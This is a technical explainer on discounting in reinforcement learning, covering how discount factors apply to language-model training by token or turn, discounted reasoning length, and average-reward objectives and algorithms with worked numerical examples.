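A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Unlike a robot's steps, which last a fixed fraction of a second, a language model's steps have no fixed length, so the designer has to decide what counts as a step before choosing γ.

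A step can be a single token, one line of a calculation, a tool call such as a web search, or a turn, in which the model reads new text from a user or tool and writes a complete response. At γ = 0.99 per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps 0.00004 of its weight. At 0.99 per turn, a reward 20 turns away keeps 0.82, even if the model writes 10,000 tokens in those turns. A token-level discount would have to be about 0.99998 to give that reward the same weight.

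The unit of discounting can also change which plan is best. Suppose an agent can finish a task in five turns of 1,000 tokens each or in ten turns of 100 tokens each. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, the final reward keeps 0.77 of its weight under the first plan and 0.60 under the second, so the first plan is better. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, the weights are 0.61 and 0.90, and the second plan is better.

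### Why γ is usually 1

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, learns which responses people prefer and then scores the language model's finished responses. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes the usual setup with PPO, in which each token is an action, γ is 1, and the reward model's score arrives only with the response's last token. Each token also carries a penalty for moving away from the original model. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives 1 as the usual value of γ.

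*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that with γ = 1, the objective is the same whether the designer treats each token or the whole response as the action. With a lower γ, the scores of longer responses are discounted more. At 0.999 per token, a 100-token answer with a score of 1 is worth 0.90, while a 1,000-token answer with a score of 2 is worth only 0.74. If both answers score −1, the long one is better, at −0.37 against −0.90, because discounting also shrinks penalties. Lowering γ to shorten answers may therefore make bad answers longer.

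Many newer programs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value function and, in its standard form, no γ. The program samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer then gets the same advantage. If two of four answers are right, each token in the right answers gets +1 and each token in the wrong ones gets −1, wherever it comes in the answer.

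Length can still matter, because *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) uses a GRPO formula that divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A token in a correct 100-token answer is therefore reinforced ten times as strongly as a token in a correct 1,000-token answer. For the same reason, a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one.

### How λ shortens the horizon

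Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for λ, which sets how quickly PPO reduces the weight on later prediction errors. Even with γ = 1, an error 100 tokens later then counts for only 0.6% of its size. This does no harm if the value function is exactly right, but early in training it is not. The final score then directly affects only the last few dozen tokens, so PPO gives more credit to choices that are rewarded soon, even though the objective has no discount.

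Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say in *Turn-PPO* that both γ and λ must be 1 when the steps are tokens. Their agents' trajectories can run to thousands of tokens, and they warn that even a tiny reduction makes the early tokens "effectively invisible" and causes training to diverge. They report testing different values only when the steps are turns.

The rule seems too strict for short answers. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) compares two values of γ for PPO on Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The model solved 88.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, at γ = 0.98 and 87.1% at γ = 1. On an easier arithmetic test, it scored 98.8% at γ = 0.98 and 98.5% at γ = 1. These differences are too small to justify recommending 0.98, but training with it clearly did not fail. If the steps are tokens, as is usual for PPO, a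 reward 100 tokens away still had 13% of its weight, and answers to such problems are often one or two hundred tokens long.

### Discounting the tokens spent on reasoning

Models trained to reason write out their working before they answer, and each extra token costs computing time. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, discount on purpose to make this working shorter. Their reward for an answer is

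R = γᴷ × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. All the tokens share the factor γᴷ. Apart from GRPO's normalisation, this avoids the problem of the missing outer weight.

Suppose one policy gets 90% of questions right with 400 reasoning tokens each, and another gets 88% right with 200. The first earns more on average if γ is above about 0.99989, and the second earns more if it is lower. In general, when γ is close to 1, the expected reward for correctness is roughly

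p × [1 − (1−γ)L],

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. Accuracy dominates as γ approaches 1, and length only decides between policies that are equally accurate. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, some threshold below 1 exists above which the best policy has the highest accuracy and, among the most accurate policies, the shortest successful answers. This is the Blackwell discount factor applied to a limited set of policies.

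The theorem does not give a practical value for γ, since the threshold depends on the model and the questions. Ayoub and colleagues recommend lowering γ until training accuracy starts to fall, so they judge the discount by a measure that is itself undiscounted. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers, so they discounted only part of it. They also added a penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model, because a model that changed too quickly could learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

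GRPO's normalisation may make this collapse more likely. Suppose all four answers to an easy question are correct and take 100, 200, 300 and 400 reasoning tokens. Without discounting, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. At γ = 0.9999, the rewards range from 0.99 for the shortest answer to 0.96 for the longest, but dividing by the standard deviation gives those two answers advantages of about +1.3 and −1.3. A γ of 0.99999 gives almost the same advantages, so moving γ closer to 1 barely weakens the pressure towards short answers on questions the model always gets right.

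The table compares models that Ayoub and colleagues trained with and without discounting. MATH and OLYMPIAD contain harder problems than GSM8K, and AIME 2025 is a competition for strong school students.

| Model and test | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
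| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

The answers became 13% to 37% shorter, with little change in accuracy on the larger tests. The improvement on AIME 2025 is weak evidence that discounting makes a model more accurate, because the test has only 30 problems and the gain was fewer than two problems. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ consistently shortened answers but could also reduce accuracy.

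### Discounts and length penalties

A designer can also penalize each token by a fixed amount, which for correct answers is almost the same as discounting. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.905 at γ = 0.9999, and 0.900 with a penalty of 0.0001 per token. Ayoub and colleagues call a small penalty per step equivalent to discounting, and suggest that several existing length penalties also put accuracy first and length second if the penalty is small enough.

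The two methods differ when the model is likely to fail, because the discount reduces only the reward for a correct answer, while the fixed penalty applies to every attempt. Suppose a hard question takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the model has a 10% chance of getting it right. With the discount, trying is worth 0.1 × 0.82, or about 0.08, which is better than the 0 for giving up immediately. With the fixed penalty, trying is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the model should give up.

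Length penalties also don't suit every task. Baronio and colleagues tried one while training a model to write programs for graphics processors and found that it made the model worse.

### Discounting turns

Baronio and colleagues' model, Kevin, writes GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. After each attempt, it receives feedback on whether the kernel works and how fast it runs, then tries again. A working kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and a broken one scores 0. The reward for each attempt is the discounted sum of its own score and the scores of all later attempts.

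The final training run used a γ of 0.4 per turn, with four turns per attempt at a task, so a score three turns later keeps only 6% of its weight. Because a turn can be very long, this discount is less short-sighted than it looks. If every turn used the initial limit of 16,384 tokens, 0.4 per turn would correspond to about 0.99994 per token.

A low γ also offsets the advantage that early turns get from having more later scores added to their reward. Suppose the four kernels score 0, 0.8, 1.3 and 2.3. At γ = 0.8, the broken first kernel gets a reward of 2.65, more than the 2.3 for the last one. At γ = 0.4, the last kernel still gets 2.3, while the first gets 0.68 as credit for leading to the others.

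Baronio and colleagues compared γ = 0.4 with γ = 0.8, and the discounted sum of later scores with their discounted maximum. The model trained with the sum and γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, while the one trained with the maximum and γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. They judged the finished model by the fastest kernel it found on each task, whichever turn it came from, so γ = 0.4 serves to assign credit and does not mean that later kernels are worth less. Kevin's best kernels ran at 1.10 times the standard speed on average, compared with 0.85 for a version trained on single turns. Both versions solved 82% of the tasks. This comparison supports training over several turns but does not isolate the effect of γ.

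Li and colleagues treat each whole response as one action and run PPO over turns, recommending γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. In a simulated online shop, their method beat token-level PPO by only 0.01 to 0.03 in average reward. The gain was clearer on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.74, compared with 2.90 under token-level PPO. GRPO training collapsed on Sokoban. *ERA* (2025) also estimates values once per turn, because agents in simulated physical environments receive their rewards by the turn.

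An agent cannot learn which tokens in a response mattered if they all receive the same credit. *VAGEN* (2025) therefore uses two discount factors. It calculates an advantage for each turn with the turn-level discount, then assigns this advantage to the last token of the response and works backwards through the other tokens with the token-level discount. Used alone, this method produced large but inconsistent gains, and training could become unstable when the environment gave few accurate intermediate rewards.

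*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two levels, setting both γ and λ to 1 per token and 0.95 per turn. The program calculates advantages at both levels, then shifts the token advantages so that their average equals the turn's advantage. If the turn's advantage is 0.6 and three tokens have advantages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.3, the program adds 0.3 to each. The final values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, so the third token still gets the most credit. Making a response longer doesn't reduce the weight of later rewards, but a reward ten turns away keeps only about 60% of its weight.

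With Qwen2.5 7B, VETTA completed 95.5% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 76.0% of those in the online shop. It had a higher overall success rate than the other training methods on all four benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used. Because VETTA also changes how the program learns values and combines advantages, these results do not show that a discount factor of 0.95 per turn is better than 1.

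The models in these turn-level experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The experiments' settings are weak evidence of how developers train the largest commercial models, for which they may use different algorithms and discounts.

### Length and time in the world

A discount on tokens or turns depends on how many of them the model uses, not on how long people wait for a result. Suppose a user asks how to invest some money, and the model can recommend a plan that pays off next month or one that pays off in 30 years. If both answers take 200 tokens, γ reduces their rewards by the same factor. The training reward arrives when the answer is finished, before either plan pays off, so any preference between the plans has to come from elsewhere, such as the scores that people or a reward model give to the two answers.

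When γ is 1, the score counts fully however long the answer is. This doesn't make the model value the distant future, because nothing that happens after the episode ends adds to the return unless the person or program giving the score takes it into account.

The number of turns can also be a poor measure of waiting time. An agent that checks once an hour whether a calculation has finished uses 24 turns in a day, and with a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, the final reward keeps 29% of its weight. If the agent can use a tool that waits for the calculation and returns the result, the same wait takes one turn and the reward keeps 95%. Training with this discount therefore encourages the agent to stop checking, even though the result arrives no sooner.

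## The argument for average reward as the objective

A language model's episode ends when its answer is complete, but continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic, managing a warehouse's stock or controlling the temperature of a data centre, have no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that the usual discounted goal is not well defined for continuing tasks when an agent uses function approximation, and that designers should maximise average reward instead.

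### Reward per step in the long run

Under a fixed policy, an agent in a continuing task usually ends up spending a stable fraction of its time in each state. These fractions form the stationary distribution, d. If chance picks the agent's current state according to d, the next state also follows d:

d(s′) = Σₛ d(s) × P(s′ | s),

where P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy.

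In the bus engine problem, suppose the manager keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one. From low mileage, the engine state moves to high half the time, and from high mileage it always returns to low. The equation then gives d(low) = 2/3 and d(high) = 1/3. The average reward, r̄, weights each state's reward by the fraction of time spent there, so it is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−0.5) = 0.5 per period.

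Average reward alone does not tell the agent which action to take in a particular state, since one action hardly affects a long-run average. For that the agent needs the differential value, h(s), which is the expected total of rewards minus the average reward, starting from s. The total stays finite because the differences cancel out in the long run. (If the process cycles with a fixed period, the running total keeps oscillating, and its average serves instead.) For the best policy, the differential values satisfy the average-reward Bellman equation:

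h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) − r̄ + expected h(next state) ]

There is no γ in it. Subtracting r̄ at every step does the job of keeping the values finite.

For the bus engine, h is 1/3 at low mileage and −2/3 at high mileage, so starting at high mileage instead of low lowers the manager's total reward by 1. At high mileage, replacing the engine gives −0.5 − 0.5 + 1/3 = −2/3, and keeping it gives 0.2 − 0.5 − 2/3, or about −0.97, so replacing it is better. Adding the same constant to every h leaves the equation true, so only the differences between states matter.

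### Policies that cannot be ranked

A policy is usually defined as optimal for a given γ if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Comparing policies state by state gives only a partial order. If policy A has the higher value in one state and policy B in another, neither ranks above the other.

This does no harm in the tabular case, because there is always a single policy that is best in every state. The agent can find it without ranking the other policies. By the policy improvement theorem, switching to a better action in one state never lowers the value of any state, so the agent can keep switching until no state has a better action.

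With function approximation, the agent may be unable to represent that policy. Suppose the bus manager can't read the mileage and can only choose a probability of replacing the engine each period, whatever its condition. The table compares two such policies, with discounted values calculated at γ = 0.9.

| Chance of replacement | Value from low mileage | Value from high mileage | Average reward |
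|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3.60 | 2.37 | 0.257 |
| 15% | 3.54 | 2.44 | 0.272 |

The first policy is better for a manager who starts with a new engine, and the second is better for one who starts with a worn engine. Of all probabilities, 8.8% is best from low mileage and 15.2% is best from high mileage, so no policy is best from both. Naik and colleagues expect this to be normal when an agent cannot represent every policy. The "best representable policy" is then undefined, so an agent cannot approach it.

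Average reward gives each policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared. In this example, the best chance of replacement is 18.0%, with an average reward of 0.274.

### How γ drops out of the objective

An obvious repair is to average the discounted values over states. If the weights are the fractions of time the agent spends in each state, γ disappears from the comparison. Call the weighted average J. The value of each state is its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so

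J = Σₛ d(s)V(s) = Σₛ d(s)r(s) + γ × Σₛ d(s) × expected V(next state).

The first sum on the right is the average reward. In the second, the current state follows d, so the next state does too, and the sum is J again. Therefore J = r̄ + γJ, which gives

J = r̄/(1−γ).

Under the policy with a 15% chance of replacement, the engine has low mileage 26% of the time. Weighting 3.54 and 2.44 by how often each state occurs gives about 2.7, ten times the average reward. Changing γ multiplies J by the same factor for every policy, so the policies' ranking stays the same. In the lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) credits this result to section 10.4 of the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

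The result doesn't depend on exponential discounting. If the first state follows d, the expected reward at every later step is r̄, so the expected weighted sum of rewards is r̄ times the sum of the weights, as long as that sum is finite. Naik and colleagues note that hyperbolic discounting is an exception, because its weights add up to infinity.

### Why Q-learning still depends on γ

An agent trained with a discount factor γ does not necessarily maximise average reward, because many common algorithms do not maximise J. One example is Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state and mostly takes the highest-valued one.

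Naik and colleagues show the difference with an agent that goes round one of two loops forever. Its only choice is at state 0, where going left earns 1 at once and going right earns 2 "after five time steps". Their figure has nine states, which fits two five-step loops with the 2 arriving on the fifth step, four steps later than the 1. Since the loops are the same length, the agent should go right if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, which means a γ above about 0.84. The right loop has twice the average reward per step, 0.4 against 0.2, whatever γ is.

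At γ = 0.5, the left loop is worth 1.03 from the junction and the right loop only 0.13, so Q-learning goes left. Averaged over all the states on each loop, the values are 0.4 for the left and 0.8 for the right, which matches the formula for J. The right loop has the higher average because the agent also spends time in the states just before the reward of 2, where the value is high. J includes those states in its average, whereas Q-learning compares the two actions only by their values at the junction.

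An algorithm could estimate discounted values and then maximise their weighted average, in which case γ would only be a tuning parameter. In Q-learning, however, γ changes which problem the agent solves.

This example supports a narrower conclusion than the argument about ranking does. The agent can represent every policy here, so for each γ there is a policy that is best in every state. Going left at γ = 0.5 is a mistake only if the designer wants the highest average reward. A designer who values a reward four steps away at a sixteenth of an immediate one should prefer going left.

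### A discount factor close enough to 1

In the two-loop example, any γ above 0.84 leads to the policy with the highest average reward. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every environment with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell optimal, also maximises average reward.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out the proof, which starts from two fixed policies. The difference between their values in a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values are equal either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies and states to compare, there is a last crossing point below 1, beyond which no comparison changes.

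A formula in Naik's lecture shows why the winner has the highest average reward:

V(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

For the original bus manager at γ = 0.9, the first two terms add up to 5.33 at low mileage, and the exact value is 5.34. If one policy's average reward is higher by 0.01, its first term is larger by 1 at γ = 0.99 and by 10 at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, this gap eventually outweighs any difference in h. If the average rewards are equal, the policies are ranked by h.

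The designer would therefore only need to choose a γ above the Blackwell discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik define this as the point above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, which is a stronger requirement than one Blackwell-optimal policy staying optimal. In one of their examples, the action that is best near γ = 1 is optimal from γ = 0.5 upwards, but another action ties with it at γ = 0.75 and is worse on either side. A program that solves the problem at γ = 0.75 could return that other action, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75 rather than 0.5.

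The threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences. If the two loops were 50 steps long instead of five, with the larger reward still on the last step, the threshold would rise from 0.84 to 0.986, and at 500 steps it would be 0.9986. An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know these delays in advance.

Raising γ until the policy stops changing is not a reliable test either. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the better of two policies can switch any number of times as γ increases, at any chosen discount factors. A policy that stays the same as γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 may therefore still change at 0.999.

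A designer who knows the environment can calculate a safe discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived the first upper bound on the threshold that needs no assumptions about how the states are connected. They use the fact that two different roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients cannot be arbitrarily close together. Since 1 is a root of the relevant polynomial, the last crossing must be some distance below 1. But the guaranteed distance can be tiny. For the two-state bus engine, the bound is roughly 1 − 4 × 10⁻²³, while the true threshold is about 0.61.

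Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve on this by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Their bound says that the threshold is at most 1/(1+ρ), where

ρ = 1 / (4 × W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C).

Here n is the number of states, M is the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and W is the largest reward after scaling all rewards to whole numbers. C is the number of ways to choose half of n+1 items, rounded down. For the bus engine, n = 2, M = 2, W = 10 and C = 3, so ρ is 1/240 and the bound is 0.996, a γ that a program can use.

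For larger random environments the bound is again very close to 1, and Allamigeon and colleagues show that this is largely unavoidable. Their difficult case works like a combination lock. In a version with ten states, the agent can do nothing and receive no reward, or accept a reward of −1 to attempt the lock. Opening it takes nine successes in a row, each with probability 1/10, and a single failure sends the agent back to the start. Once the lock opens, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever. On average the agent loses about a billion in reward before the lock opens, so trying is worthwhile only if γ is above roughly 1 − 10⁻⁹.

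If nothing in the environment is random, the requirements are milder. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that an effective horizon of 8Wn³ steps is enough to maximise average reward. For the two five-step loops, the bound is 11,664 steps, although about six would be enough.

Calculating any of these bounds requires knowing the number of states and the exact form of the probabilities, which a learning agent rarely does. A very high γ also makes learning slower and often less stable. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, add that γ can be too close to 1 for a computer's limited precision. The shared term r̄/(1−γ) becomes so large that rounding hides the differences in h between policies with the same average reward.

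### Value from the starting state

Later work often repeats the argument about ranking. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) cites it and calls discounting a "crutch" for reaching the real goal, long-term average performance. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives it as one reason to avoid discounting in continuing tasks. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses it to justify training pricing programs on average reward.

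A designer can still give every policy a single discounted score by specifying how likely each starting state is and averaging the discounted values with those weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the discounted objective as one such expected return. The designer can then compare any two policies, even if the agent cannot represent every possible policy. The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong, because their argument applies to the state-by-state definition of optimality and not to every objective that contains a discount.

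Naik and colleagues reject this objective for continuing tasks because it gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life. The agent may never return to its starting states and may spend most of its time in states that are very different from them.

For the bus manager who can't read the mileage, maximizing discounted reward noticeably lowers the average reward when γ is low but barely affects it when γ is high. If the company always starts with a new engine and γ is 0.9, the discounted objective is highest when the manager replaces the engine with probability 8.8%. This policy's average reward is about 6% below the best possible. The objective puts all its weight on starting from low mileage, but under this policy the engine has low mileage only 16% of the time. At γ = 0.99, the best replacement probability is 17.1% starting from a new engine and 17.7% starting from a worn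 one, and both give an average reward within 0.1% of the best possible.

The example also shows a limit of Blackwell's theorem. The best chance of replacement from a new engine approaches 18.0% as γ rises but doesn't reach it at any γ below 1. The theorem assumes a finite number of policies, while this manager can choose any probability. Ayoub and colleagues' threshold for language models makes the same assumption. With a neural network whose parameters vary continuously, there may be no γ at which the discounted and average-reward goals agree exactly.

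Whether early rewards get too much importance depends on why the designer is discounting. If the company pays interest on its debts, money earned in the first year is worth more than money earned in the twentieth, and the discounted value from the starting state is the right score. If γ is there only to keep sums finite or reduce noise, Naik and colleagues' objection is a good one. Nota and Thomas showed that a policy-gradient program that omits the outer weight γᵗ does not follow the gradient of that discounted value anyway.

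### Rewards that the average ignores

Average reward has the opposite problem. No finite stretch of rewards affects it, because dividing a fixed amount by an ever larger number of steps gives zero in the limit. A policy that loses a million in its first year and then earns 0.5 per step has the same average reward as one that earns 0.5 per step from the beginning.

Dewanto and Gallagher discuss an environment with two states in which every policy has an average reward of −1, so this criterion ranks them all equally. The following rewards fit their description. In the first state, the quick action earns 10 and moves the agent to the second state, where it loses 1 per step forever. The slow action earns 5 and moves the agent there only half the time. Both policies collect an expected total of 10 in the first state, but the slow one stays there for two steps on average instead of one, so its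 losses start a step later on average.

Bias optimality fixes this by first selecting the policies with the highest average reward, then choosing the one among them with the highest differential value in every state. ("Bias" is an older name for the differential value and has nothing to do with estimation error.) The quick policy's differential value in the first state is 10 − (−1) = 11. The slow policy gains 5 − (−1) = 6 per step for an average of two steps, for a total of 12, so it is bias optimal. Discounting favors the slow policy only if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

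Some ties remain even after this step, because two policies can have equal average rewards and equal differential values but collect their rewards in a different order. Further criteria compare, one after another, the smaller terms that make up the error in the formula for V(s). Blackwell optimality means satisfying all of these criteria. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the number of criteria needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of states.

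Bias optimality only breaks ties between policies with the same average reward, so it doesn't make the agent impatient. If one policy has an average reward of 0.5 and another has 0.5001 after losing a million, the agent chooses the second without comparing their differential values. It will also give up about a billion in reward to open the combination lock. Koopmans's sensitivity axiom, that a change in the first period alone can matter, holds again under bias optimality, but a planner could still starve the first generation for a tiny permanent gain.

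In standard economic theory, a firm that undercuts a cartel earns more today but loses later when its rivals retaliate, so collusion pays only if the firm is patient enough. Training the pricing programs on average reward removes the incentive to undercut for a one-time gain, so it may produce more collusion than one would expect from firms that discount future profits.

Because average reward ignores delay, it may not even have a best policy. Suppose an agent starts in a room that gives no reward, and pressing a button moves it permanently to a workshop that gives a reward of 1 per step. The workshop also has a button, and pressing it forfeits that step's reward. If the agent must press with the same probability p in both places, its average reward is 1−p for any p above 0, but 0 at p = 0 because it never leaves the first room. Every positive p does worse than a smaller positive one, so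 no p is best. The discounted value from the first room does have a maximum, at p = 1/11 when γ is 0.99.

Naik and colleagues claim that average reward always has an optimal representable policy. The button example shows that this is true only under further conditions. The claim fails there because of the jump at p = 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that such jumps can also make gradient methods inefficient.

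### Conditions on the environment

For each policy to have a single average reward, the starting state must also make no difference in the long run. One standard assumption is that the environment is unichain, meaning that under each policy the agent can end up for good in only one group of states. According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, checking whether an environment is unichain is NP-hard even when the whole environment is known, so no efficient general method is known.

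Learning algorithms often also require the environment to be communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. An environment in which a robot can break beyond repair fails this condition. Kazemi and colleagues found that designers can also violate this condition by accident. When a goal depends on the agent's past behaviour, designers add a record of that behaviour to the state, and some entries in the record may be impossible to undo. Kazemi and colleagues had to construct the record so that the agent could still reach every state.

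Even in a communicating environment, a policy may never use the connecting routes. Its average reward then depends on where it starts, and the problem of ranking policies arises again. Suppose a delivery robot works in one of two buildings and never leaves it, and the designer has to choose one setting for both. Setting X earns 3 per step in the first building and 1 in the second, while setting Y earns 2 in each. X is better in the first building and Y in the second. To choose between them, the designer has to specify how likely the robot is to start in each building, just as in the discounted case.

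## Algorithms that maximise average reward

An agent that maximises average reward has to learn the differential value of each action and the average reward. Every value update depends on the average reward, and the main tabular algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate it.

### Three ways to estimate the average reward

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. The three algorithms below all modify Q-learning by removing γ and subtracting an estimate of the average reward:

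δ = r − estimate + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here δ is the temporal-difference error and α is the learning rate.

R-learning, which Anton Schwartz introduced in 1993, stores the estimate as a number ρ with its own learning rate β. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, describe the rule. The agent updates ρ only after taking the action it currently rates highest:

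ρ ← ρ + β[r + max Q(s′, ·) − max Q(s, ·) − ρ]

RVI (relative value iteration) Q-learning estimates the average reward from its table of action values instead of storing a separate estimate. In each update, Jinane Abounadi, Dimitri Bertsekas and Vivek Borkar (2001) subtract f(Q), a number computed from the table, such as the value of one fixed state-action pair. If all the values drift upwards, f(Q) rises and pushes them back down. When the table stops changing, f(Q) equals the best average reward.

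Differential Q-learning, by Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton (2021), stores an estimate R̄ and updates it after every step with the same error as the values:

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ,

where η sets how fast R̄ moves relative to the values.

A two-state example shows how the algorithm works. From state B, the agent's only action takes it to state A and earns 2. From A, it can go to B and earn 0, or stay and earn 0.6. Alternating between the states earns 1 per step on average, so it is better than staying at A. Every estimate starts at 0, α and η are both ½, and the agent starts at B.

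| Step | Move | Reward | δ | New value of the action | New R̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B to A | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A to B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 3 | B to A | 2 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| 4 | A to B | 0 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 5 | B to A | 2 | 0.23 | 1.43 | 0.91 |
| 6 | A to B | 0 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.94 |

R̄ and the gap between the two values are both approaching 1. Suppose the agent returns to A, which brings R̄ to 0.96, and then tries staying there. The error is 0.6 − 0.96 + 0.45 − 0 = 0.09, so the value of staying becomes about 0.05. That is well below the 0.45 for going to B, so the agent keeps to the loop.

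The exploratory step did not lower R̄, although its reward was below average. Once the value of staying is accurate, the error from staying is zero and R̄ doesn't change. In R-learning, updating ρ on the same step would pull it towards 0.6, so Schwartz's rule skips that update.

Differential Q-learning is a form of RVI Q-learning. Each update changes one entry of the table by αδ and R̄ by η times as much, so R̄ always equals its starting value plus η times the total change in the table. After six steps, for example, R̄ is ½ × (1.43 + 0.45) = 0.94. The number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward can therefore be computed from the table, as in RVI Q-learning.

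Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025) allow a much wider choice of f(Q) in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*. Apart from technical conditions, f(Q) only has to increase when the same positive constant is added to every entry of Q.

### What convergence requires

Convergence is harder to prove without γ, because the Bellman update no longer shrinks a constant difference between two value tables. Researchers therefore measure the difference by its span, the gap between its largest and smallest entries. Adding a constant to the difference doesn't change its span, but a single update may not shrink the span either.

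In the two-state loop, if two tables differ by 3 at A and 1 at B, a full update makes them differ by 1 at A and 3 at B, and the next update swaps the numbers back, so the span stays at 2. Moving each table only halfway towards its updated version makes the difference 2 in both states, so the span falls to zero. A learning rate below 1 shrinks the span in this way, and so does a chance of staying in the same state.

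In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) study agents that choose between options lasting several steps. They prove that the span shrinks after enough consecutive updates if the environment is unichain and every state has some chance of repeating. Their algorithms' expected squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k updates.

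The learning rates must also have an infinite sum, so that the agent can correct any initial error, and a finite sum of squares, so that noise dies out. A rate of 1/n at the nth update of an entry meets both conditions. RVI Q-learning also has to update every state-action pair in at least some fixed fraction of steps, whereas discounted Q-learning only has to keep updating each one, however rarely.

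These proofs took more than two decades to get right. According to Yu and colleagues, the 2001 proof relied on an unproved assertion, and later papers by Wan, Naik and Sutton argued the same step incorrectly. Yu and colleagues repaired that step in a companion paper.

They also replace the unichain condition with a weaker one, that the environment is weakly communicating. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other within one group of states, and that it eventually leaves every state outside the group for good, whatever it does. An agent following a single policy may then settle in different parts of the environment depending on where it starts, provided that some other policy could move it between them.

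The Bellman equation can then have many solutions that differ by more than a constant. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for staying in either of two rooms and 0 for moving between them. The best average reward is 1. The equation holds as long as neither room's value exceeds the other's by more than 1, since otherwise moving would look better than staying. Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's estimates approach the set of solutions, though they could in principle keep changing from one solution to another. They also prove that, with stricter conditions on the learning rates and the timing of updates, the estimates settle on one solution, which depends on the agent's experience.

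### Actions that take different amounts of time

Many actions take more than one time step. Suppose a courier can choose between a job that pays 6 and takes three hours and one that pays 5 and takes two. The natural objective is reward per hour, so the shorter job is better because it pays 2.5 per hour and the longer one pays 2.

To handle this, the algorithm subtracts R̄ times the action's duration instead of R̄ alone. With R̄ at 2.5, the long job scores 6 − 7.5 = −1.5 and the short one scores 5 − 5 = 0. Durations may be random, and Yu and colleagues' version estimates their expected values from data. The group's convergence results also cover this case.

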